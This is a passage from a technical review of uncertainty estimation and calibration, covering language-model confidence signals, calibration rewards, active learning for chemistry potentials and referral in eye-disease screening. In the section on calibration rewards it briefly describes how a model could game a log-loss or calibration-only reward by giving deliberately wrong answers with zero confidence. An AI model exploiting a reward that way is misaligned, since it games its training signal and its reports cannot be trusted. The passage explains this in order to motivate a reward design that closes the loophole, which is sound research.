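$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats.}$$

The semantic entropy of ten answers to the same question is 0 if all ten mean the same, however differently the model phrased them, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. The value is not a probability of error, so a developer who wants to withhold uncertain answers has to choose the threshold using labelled questions.

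Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and simple mathematics. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal features. The classifier did worse on questions that differed from its training questions, while semantic entropy can be computed without labelled examples. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in more capable models.

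The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. When asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, one model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these into separate groups and therefore reported uncertainty. A more basic limitation is that semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy would flag these answers because they differ. If the model had learned one wrong date and repeated it, the entropy would be zero.

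The four signals differ in what they require and in whether they are intrinsic:

| Signal | Requirements | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer option | Token probabilities and a list of options | Intrinsic, in the same sense as plain softmax |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a second query | Post-hoc |
| Stated confidence | The text of the answer | Intrinsic if training teaches the model to report it |
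| Semantic entropy | About ten answers and a model to compare them | Post-hoc |

### Before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes calibration plots for GPT-4 on four-option multiple-choice questions, before and after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the post-trained one was clearly less so. A loss of ability does not explain the difference, since the report found that both versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

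Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Pretraining minimises log loss, so if raising or lowering all the high probabilities by the same factor would reduce that loss, further training would adjust them. Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, and Kadavath and colleagues observe that it tends to concentrate probability on the outputs with the highest reward. In their models, a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three tests. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature cannot correct.

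Newer models can be much better calibrated than older ones. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at the same probability.

Results since then conflict. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measured a calibration error of 0.195 in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.113, and a further round of training designed to restore calibration reduced it to 0.024. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models, including models with under a billion parameters, are calibrated even over the meanings of their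 answers, and that post-training can destroy this calibration. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained Qwen3 model had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the pretrained one at every size it compared, with all three certainty signals it tested.

These studies used different models, training methods and signals, so "post-training harms calibration" is too general a rule. One possible cause of harm is the preferences of the people who rate answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident and fluent answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident. The strength of this effect presumably depends on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to reward.

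### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI or did the work there, trace false answers to both stages of training. Pretraining produces them because many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could deduce them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the data. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for imitating text in which people usually give a date.

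Post-training could teach the model to withhold such answers. The usual benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for an answer containing false statements.

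They propose adding a stated threshold $t$ to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and each wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > t.$$

This is Chow's rule with a loss of $1 - t$ for each referral. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 0.9. Suppose two models get the same 100 questions and give the same answers to 60 of them. On the other 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses.

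| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy score | Score at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Always guesses | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63 | −48 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the second model higher, although it makes more than seven times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a few special tests for false answers will not help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They want the thresholds built into those benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where a model repairs software and gets credit only if its changes pass the tests.

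They identify an incentive but do not measure how much of the guessing it causes. The remedy also requires the model to have a usable certainty signal. A model that overestimates its chances of being correct would still guess too often, even with a penalty of 9 points per error.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually applies the same right-or-wrong scoring during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model also has to report a good confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

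$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared gap between confidence and correctness that the Brier score averages. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong one with zero confidence earns 0.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

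The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward for any other stated confidence, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40 and stating 0.5 gives 0.45. When the model states the true probability, its average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the reward.

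The log loss also favours truthful confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can score higher here than a sincere one. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported truthfully, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as an exploit that the bounded Brier penalty rules out. Rewarding calibration alone has a similar weakness, since a model can get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

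Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

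| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
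| Calibration reward (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. With the ordinary reward, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities were informative, and they ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did on HotpotQA, though RLCR ranked answers best on the other tests. Damani and colleagues judged the token probabilities a poor signal because they were far too high, as the reasoning had usually reached an answer before the model wrote it down. Temperature scaling might correct this on familiar questions.

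When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematical problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier achieved the same ECE and ranked the answers better (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67), but it requires running a second large model.

The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the extra analysis. When the researchers dropped the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and the model wrote fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

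An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. RLCR also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so that their confidences summed to more than 1. The derivation shows which report earns the most reward, but a model can only approximate it, and less accurately on questions unlike those in training.

### Confident answers that other models reject

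A calibration reward requires control over training, and semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. In 2026 a group led from MIT proposed comparing a model's answers with those of other companies' models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use a score $s$ for how similar two answers are in meaning and calculate three quantities from it:

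$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{others}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{self}}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among the model's own answers, and $\bar s_{\text{others}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers. If a model always gives the same wrong date, $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0. But if $\bar s_{\text{others}}$ is 0.3, $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.7, and the error shows up as disagreement with the other models. $U_{\text{total}}$ measures only how far the model's answers are from those of the others. Hamidieh and colleagues describe it as the sum of two kinds of uncertainty, but the model's consistency with itself cancels out of that sum.

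They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics. The total used ten answers, two from each model, and the comparison signal used ten answers from one model. The total ranked answers better and was more useful for deciding which to withhold. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had significantly higher cross-model disagreement than the right ones. This difference weakened as the model's own answers varied more.

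The signal works best when a question has one right answer. According to the MIT News article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, it may do worse on open-ended tasks, where good answers can differ. The signal also depends on the models making different mistakes. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and if they all picked up the same misconception, they would agree on it.

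Hamidieh and colleagues call $U_{\text{self}}$ aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise. That label doesn't fit a question about someone's birthday, because more data could supply the date. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the same kind of variation to missing knowledge.

### Newer models

Stated confidence was still unreliable in models released in 2025. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models on rating texts for social scientists. When the models rated how much emotional arousal a passage expresses, the calibration error of their stated confidence was 0.67 for GPT-5-mini, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.49 for GPT-5-nano. If GPT-5-mini's error was entirely overconfidence, the model was right on at most a third of the passages. On a humour task, the error was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano.

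Platt scaling, which adjusts confidences with a slope and an offset fitted on 1,000 labelled texts per dataset, reduced all these errors to below 0.04. Temperature scaling left errors of 0.31 to 0.38 on the arousal task. It can lower a single confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, which is too high for a model that is usually wrong.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* reports a similar result for smaller models that answer questions about medical images. On open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042, whereas a prompt meant to elicit better confidences lowered it only to 0.356. In both studies, the correction needed labelled data from the task. A low ECE after correction does not show that the confidences can separate right answers from wrong ones.

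Language models struggled to abstain when they should have on AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that includes unanswerable questions, and training for reasoning often made them worse at this. Damani and colleagues cite this result, along with other work which found that longer reasoning can increase overconfidence, but also that a model can improve its calibration by examining its own reasoning.

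None of these results covers the most capable models of late 2026, and a more capable model is not necessarily better calibrated. On both rating tasks above, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had a larger calibration error than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano.

### Long answers and tasks with tools

A long answer can be right in some places and wrong in others, so a single confidence score for the whole answer tells the reader little. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, the software generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each one three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy. The average detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy only once the system rejected the most doubtful fifth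 or more of the claims.

A language model using tools may search for documents, run programs and base each step on earlier results. Confidence in the individual steps is then a poor guide to the outcome. If a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time. In practice, the steps are not independent. One misleading document can cause errors in all the later steps, but a failed software test can reveal a mistake in time to fix it. A useful signal for the user would therefore have to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed and update that estimate as results come in.

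Kadavath and colleagues found a limited form of such updating. Their P(IK) signal rose when the prompt included a relevant document and also changed when it included hints for math problems, although they had trained the signal only on questions without documents or hints. The researchers supplied the documents, whereas a model that searches for its own also has to estimate whether it has found the right ones.

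## Chemistry models that show developers where data are missing

Developers can also use a certainty signal to decide which examples to add to a network's training data, a practice called active learning. It is most useful where inputs are plentiful but their true values are hard to obtain, as in chemistry. Software can propose vast numbers of molecules, but computing one molecule's properties from quantum mechanics can take hours on a large computer.

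The usual method for such computations is density functional theory (DFT). Some networks learn from DFT results to predict a single property of a compound. Others, called neural network potentials, predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, so that software can simulate how the atoms move.

### The active-learning loop

Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies and describe the loop in four steps.

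1. Software generates candidate arrangements of atoms, for example by simulating their motion with the current network.
2. A certainty signal scores each candidate.
3. DFT supplies the true values for the least certain ones.
4. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged dataset.

The loop repeats until, for instance, the uncertainty stays below a chosen threshold. A developer can score a large pool of candidates at once, or check the signal at every step of a running simulation and pause for a DFT calculation when the uncertainty is too high. FLARE, a 2020 program that uses a Gaussian process instead of a deep network, took the second approach with silver iodide and needed only 39 DFT calculations. The resulting model reproduced the sharp rise in silver-ion mobility near 420 kelvin.

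### Distance in the last hidden layer

Heather Kulik's group at MIT proposed a certainty signal for deep networks that requires no change to training. In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 1,901 metal complexes, which are molecules in which a metal atom is bound to surrounding groups. The network predicted the energy difference between two arrangements of the metal's electrons. They tested it on 116 complexes chosen to differ from the training set, taken from a database of experimentally known structures. The mean error was 1.5 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) on the training data and 8.6 kcal/mol on the test complexes.

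The network's last hidden layer turns each complex $x$ into 200 numbers, $h(x)$. The signal is the average distance from these numbers to those of the $k$ nearest training complexes, with $k$ between 1 and 10:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

Kulik told Chemistry World that the network removes unhelpful details and amplifies important ones before this layer. Distances based on the original 155 input features don't benefit from this filtering, so differences in irrelevant features can make a molecule seem far from the training data.

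A distance has no units of energy, so Janet and colleagues converted it into an error estimate. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that grows with distance:

$$\text{variance} = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\, d$$

They fitted the two constants on about 20 of the test complexes. For example, if $\sigma_1$ were 8 and $\sigma_2$ were 12, a complex at distance 0 would get a standard deviation of 8 kcal/mol, and one at distance 1 would get $\sqrt{64 + 144}$, or about 14.

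They compared this estimate with the spread of predictions across ten networks and across repeated dropout passes. In a second test, they applied a network trained on about 6,600 small organic molecules to 127,000 others. The table shows how many errors fell within one and two times the standard deviation each method reported.

| Signal | Metal complexes: within one | Within two | Organic molecules: within one | Within two |
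|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, converted to an error | 77% | 92% | 77% | 95% |
| Ensemble of ten | 44% | 77% | 44% | 72% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 37% | 66% | – | – |
| Expected for a normal distribution | 68% | 95% | 68% | 95% |

Part of this advantage probably comes from the conversion, because the distance was calibrated on labelled examples of the new complexes and the ensemble's spread was not. On the metal complexes, the distance correlated with the actual errors about as strongly as the other two signals, but it was better at excluding the largest errors. The network could predict 76 of the 116 complexes with a mean error below 6 kcal/mol using a cutoff on the distance, compared with 64 using a cutoff on the distance between input features. For the organic molecules, a tolerance of 3.5 kcal/mol left more than 4,200 usable predictions with the distance, only about 3% of the test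 set, and 74 with the ensemble.

Developers can also use these cutoffs to decide when to retrain. If many compounds of interest lie beyond the distance at which errors become unacceptable, the network needs training data near them. Janet and colleagues added the ten least certain test complexes to the training set, enlarging it by 0.5%, and the mean error fell from 8.6 to 7.1 kcal/mol. Leaving those ten out of the test without retraining reduced it to 7.7, so only about 0.6 kcal/mol of the improvement came from retraining. Choosing the ten by ensemble or dropout uncertainty reduced the error less, but the main comparison did not include ten randomly chosen complexes.

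Later work adopted the distance but found that its quality depends on which features are used to compute it. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) uses it as the input to conformal prediction. In *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024), distances between the features of individual atoms were better calibrated than distances between whole systems. For one network, EquiformerV2, distances were better calibrated when computed from the features of a less accurate network than from its own. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Temperature-Induced Solid-Solid Phase Transitions in Inorganic Materials* (2025), which used such distances in a search for new materials, notes that the field still lacks a standard way to measure them.

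### The Pacific Northwest tool

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, applied certainty signals to neural network potentials that others had already trained on broad collections of materials. According to PNNL's *It’s Time to Get Comfortable with Uncertainty in AI Model Training* (2025), the method identifies predictions that fall outside a network's training and shows where more data would help. Jenna Bilbrey Pope and Sutanay Choudhury's team tested the method on MACE, a widely applicable potential, by examining how well MACE had learned the energies of particular families of materials. The team published the code in SNAP, a toolkit meant to work with any neural network potential for chemistry.

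Bilbrey Pope said that some uncertainty models are overconfident even when the error is high, and that SNAP's measure reduces this problem. She recommended looking at uncertainty in both the prediction and the training data, a distinction similar to that between model ignorance and data noise. Choudhury wants to be able to state, for example, 85% confidence that one catalyst is better than another. That would require calibrated probabilities for comparisons, which is stricter than finding the training examples most worth adding.

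The announcement does not report how often the signal catches out-of-range predictions or describe any retraining experiment, so it is evidence that developers can get such a tool, but not that using it improves their networks. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) provides more specific evidence about MACE. It describes a method that attaches several output modules to one shared network and measures how much they disagree. In models built for particular datasets, this disagreement correlated well with the true force errors.

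### Uncertain examples and random ones

Active learning is useful only if uncertain examples improve a network more than the same number of random ones. Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022) tested this on a flexible, drug-like molecule in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They started with 50 arrangements of its atoms from a simulation at 300 kelvin, then added 50 more from the same temperature, chosen either for highest uncertainty or at random. They used two measures of uncertainty, the disagreement among ten networks and, much as in DDU, a density fitted to the last features of a single network.

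On three test sets of rarely seen molecular shapes, training on uncertain examples instead of random ones lowered the mean force error by 17% to 40% and the largest error by 19% to 55%. The gain was minimal on ordinary test sets from simulations at three temperatures. The gain was also generally smaller when the researchers started with 100 arrangements. Uncertain examples thus helped most where the original data were sparse, so an average over common cases would not have shown most of the benefit.

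Ananth and Yue (2026) also compared several signals in *AdaptNTK*. Their own signal, which resembles the Laplace approximation, measures how strongly a prediction responds to weights that the training data leave poorly determined. The table shows how well each signal ranked force errors in simulations of four molecules, its calibration error after correction, and the force error after active learning with 1,000 examples from a separate collection of chemical reactions.

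| Signal | Rank correlation with error | Calibration error | Force error after active learning (kcal/mol per ångström) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptNTK | 0.68 | 0.013 | About 1.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.64 | 0.015 | About 4 |
| SWAG (weights sampled near one solution) | 0.46 | 0.048 | 6–7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.35 | 0.011 | 6–7 |
| Evidential network | 0.30 | 0.024 | About 11 |

Dropout had the lowest calibration error but ranked errors poorly and was little use for choosing examples. Random selection did worse than AdaptNTK and the ensemble throughout. The inventors ran these tests themselves and did not include methods that select for variety, which could also outperform random selection.

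Much of AdaptNTK's advantage came from avoiding near-duplicates. If a simulation produces twenty almost identical arrangements, all twenty may have high uncertainty, although one DFT calculation would settle most of them. After choosing an example $x'$, AdaptNTK therefore lowers the uncertainty $U$ of each remaining candidate $x$:

$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U(x) - \frac{U(x, x')^2}{\lambda + U(x')}$$

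Here $U(x, x')$ measures how closely the two examples are related, and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the uncertainty of an exact duplicate drops from 1 to 1 − 1/1.1, or about 0.09, while that of an unrelated candidate stays at 1. This update needs neither the true value of $x'$ nor retraining. Without the update, the force error after 1,000 examples was about 3 instead of 1.2.

Other comparisons also favour choosing new training data by uncertainty. In a review, Chepkasov and colleagues describe a simulation of lithium at its melting point that used a simpler model. Adding only arrangements outside the training data took about 50 extra DFT calculations, and the simulation never failed. Adding one every 100 steps took 1,500 calculations, and the simulation still failed at times. Shapeev, who co-wrote the review, helped develop the uncertainty-based method.

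In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), a model of tungsten trained on 4% of the DFT data with the help of an uncertainty signal matched one trained on all of it. This shows that most of the data were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a random 4% would have done worse.

### Useless picks and missed errors

Uncertainty signals can favour extreme or distorted arrangements with little relevance to the intended use, according to a 2026 paper by Nair and Foppa that Chepkasov and colleagues cite. In at least one case, random selection produced a better potential. One remedy combines uncertainty with a penalty for implausibly high energies. Kang and colleagues used such a rule in 2025 to repair two potentials that had very low test errors but behaved wrongly in rare events. One did not form a defect that appears spontaneously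 in copper iodide, and the other produced a stable state that does not exist. About 300 to 330 additional DFT calculations corrected both.

Errors that the signal misses are harder to repair, because the developer never runs the calculations that would reveal them. Janet and colleagues describe a manganese complex for which the network's prediction was wrong by 32 kcal/mol. The ensemble and dropout gave standard deviations below 3, and even the distance gave only 9.4. They add that strong penalties on large weights can make an ensemble's members agree on inputs far from the training data. Chepkasov and colleagues review several recent comparisons in which ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with true error, and the correlation changed from round to round.

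Catching nearly all the large errors can also eliminate most of the savings. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, catching them required a threshold so low that it marked most arrangements for recalculation.

Active learning also makes progress harder to measure because it deliberately selects unusual examples. Errors on held-out examples from the same selection may not match errors in use. Chepkasov and colleagues recommend comparing selection methods with the same starting model, training procedure and number of DFT calculations, and measuring the quantity that chemists need. They cite a benchmark in which the energies were accurate to about 0.01 electronvolts, but the barriers that atoms must cross to move through a material were off by 0.74 electronvolts.

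### Why chemistry suits the method

Chemistry largely avoids two of the problems that can make referral fail. A program can start a DFT calculation whenever the signal passes a threshold, so no one has to heed a warning. DFT also does not depend on the network's training data, so a molecule unfamiliar to the network is not necessarily harder for DFT.

Repeating a density functional theory (DFT) calculation gives the same answer apart from small numerical errors, so high uncertainty usually means the network lacks data that another calculation can supply. When labels are noisy, an uncertainty signal that includes data noise would lead developers to collect labels that barely improve the network.

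The developer knows how much computing time each calculation takes, and can choose the threshold by weighing that time against accuracy. Chepkasov and colleagues report one test in which a more permissive threshold reduced the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical force error hardly changed, but the largest error rose.

*When Forces Disagree* points out that fast certainty signals from a single network typically require the original training data, which users of a pretrained potential may not have. DFT is itself an approximation, so if it gives the wrong energy for a material, the network will learn the same error from further DFT calculations. Correcting that error takes experimental measurements or another source of data.

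## Eye-disease screening that refers uncertain images to doctors

Cases that a network finds uncertain may also be difficult for the doctor who receives them, which is not a problem when the cases go to a DFT calculation. Researchers have repeatedly tested this kind of referral on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes that can lead to blindness. Timely treatment can prevent the loss of sight, but there are too few specialists to examine everyone at risk.

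### Referral by dropout uncertainty

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues developed their networks using 35,126 retinal photographs from a public competition on the website Kaggle. Clinicians had graded every image from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). One network learned to detect any disease, and another to detect disease that was more than mild. They tested the networks on 53,576 other images from the competition and 1,200 from a separate collection called Messidor.

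Both networks were convolutional, with dropout after every convolutional layer. The certainty signal was the standard deviation of the disease probability across repeated Monte Carlo dropout passes. One image had an average probability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly labelled it healthy. Another had an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly labelled it diseased.

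Leibig and colleagues then removed the most uncertain images, as if referring them to a specialist, and measured performance on the rest. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one.

| Test images | Task | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
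| Kaggle | Any disease | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | More than mild disease | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any disease | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | More than mild disease | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

On the harder Kaggle task, referring a fifth of the images raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. Britain's National Health Service requires a screening system to find 85% of patients with sight-threatening disease and to clear 80% of those without it. The networks met this standard on Messidor without referring any images.

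The plain softmax value was worse for choosing which images to refer. In the task of detecting any disease, referral based on softmax gave a lower AUC on the remaining Kaggle images than random referral did, up to a referral rate of about 30%. Later eye studies did not find softmax so poor, so this result may depend on the network.

Many of the uncertain images were probably hard for people too. The most uncertain ones came mainly from the two grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased". With a cut-off of 0.2 on the standard deviation, nearly 20% of the referred images belonged to patients whose other eye had the opposite label, compared with about 8% of the retained ones. Uncertainty was less useful for recognising images that were not retinas, because its values for ordinary photographs overlapped with those for the Kaggle retinas. A separate model of the network's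 features detected non-retinal images much better.

### American training images and Indian patients

Messidor was easier for the networks than the Kaggle images, so it was a mild test of how well the signal works when the images change. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. They trained twelve kinds of model on the Kaggle images, which come from the United States, and tested them on 2,929 images from India, which were noisier and came from different equipment. The task was to detect disease that was more than mild, and the signal was the entropy of the averaged prediction.

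The table shows six of the twelve. The rank-1 version of variational inference learns probability distributions only for a small set of adjustments to each layer. Each ensemble has three members.

| Method | Accuracy, US images: none → half referred | Accuracy, Indian images: none → half referred | AUC, Indian images: none → half → 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 88.6% → 95.9% | 86.2% → 87.6% | 0.922 → 0.801 → 0.554 |
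| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% → 97.4% | 86.8% → 88.1% | 0.940 → 0.874 → 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% → 97.2% | 87.5% → 92.4% | 0.942 → 0.912 → 0.674 |
| Variational inference | 85.7% → 94.5% | 84.1% → 92.1% | 0.914 → 0.938 → 0.930 |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 87.8% → 95.4% | 87.0% → 93.7% | 0.932 → 0.949 → 0.942 |
| Ensemble of rank-1 networks | 89.3% → 96.9% | 88.3% → 93.5% | 0.941 → 0.949 → 0.924 |

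Referring half of the Indian images raised AUC for only the last three methods in the table and lowered it for the other nine. Band and colleagues concluded that those nine models' uncertainty was no better than random for choosing which images to refer. All twelve models became more accurate on the retained half, but the dropout network improved only slightly. It got 132 out of 1,000 Indian images wrong, and the uncertain half contained about 72 of those errors, compared with the 66 expected in a random half. On American images, the uncertain half contained about 78 of 91 errors.

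Referral can raise accuracy but lower AUC because it removes the doubtful cases and leaves the confident mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The network gives 80 of them a score of 0.6, 10 a score of 0.95 and the last 10 a score of 0.02. Of the 900 healthy patients, 800 score 0.05, 60 score 0.4 and 40 score 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network makes 50 errors, so its accuracy is 95%, and its AUC is 0.90. Referring the 180 patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 leaves 820 patients and 10 errors, which raises accuracy to 98.8%. But half of the 20 remaining diseased patients score below every healthy one, so the AUC falls to 0.50. A clinic that looked only at accuracy would not notice that the network now misses half of the diseased patients it diagnoses automatically.

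The usual test, diagnostic performance before any referral, did not reveal the problem. Every model had a higher AUC on the Indian images than on the American ones. Nearly all the models met the NHS standard on the Indian images, while only the dropout models had met it on the American images. A hospital that checked only diagnostic performance could have concluded that the system was ready for Indian patients, although its safeguard of referring uncertain images to doctors had largely stopped working.

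### What the doctor adds

The figures so far cover only the images that the network keeps, but patients also depend on how accurately doctors read the referred ones. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and the clinic refers 200 of them to doctors, including 60 that the network got wrong. The network then makes 40 errors on the 800 images it keeps, which lowers its error rate from 10% to 5%. If doctors misread 15% of the referred images, they add 30 errors, for a total of 70. If they misread 40%, they add 80, and the total is 120, more than the 100 errors the network would make without referral.

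Referral reduces errors only if doctors err on less than 30% of the referred images, because the network itself gets 60 of those 200 wrong. If doctors err on 15% of the referred images and 3% of the other 800, they would make 54 errors reading all 1,000 images alone. The combined system would make 70, but the doctors would read only a fifth of the images. Referral can therefore be worthwhile because it saves work, even if it does not produce the fewest errors.

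*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* gives an example of recognising signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. Physicians were right on 80.8% of the images and the network on 84.7%. When the network read first and passed uncertain images to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%. When the physician read first and passed uncertain images to the network, it was 82.4%. The margins of error overlap, but the results suggest that accuracy depends partly on whether the network or the physician reads first.

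### Training a network to defer

An ordinary certainty signal describes only the network. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead proposed training on examples of the expert's decisions, so that the system adapts to the person who will receive the referred cases. This approach is known as learned deferral. In a common version, the network has an extra output $d$ for "defer" alongside the $K$ classes. With $q$ for the softmax values over all $K+1$ outputs and $y$ for the right class, one suitable loss is

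$$L = -\log q_y - m \log q_d,$$

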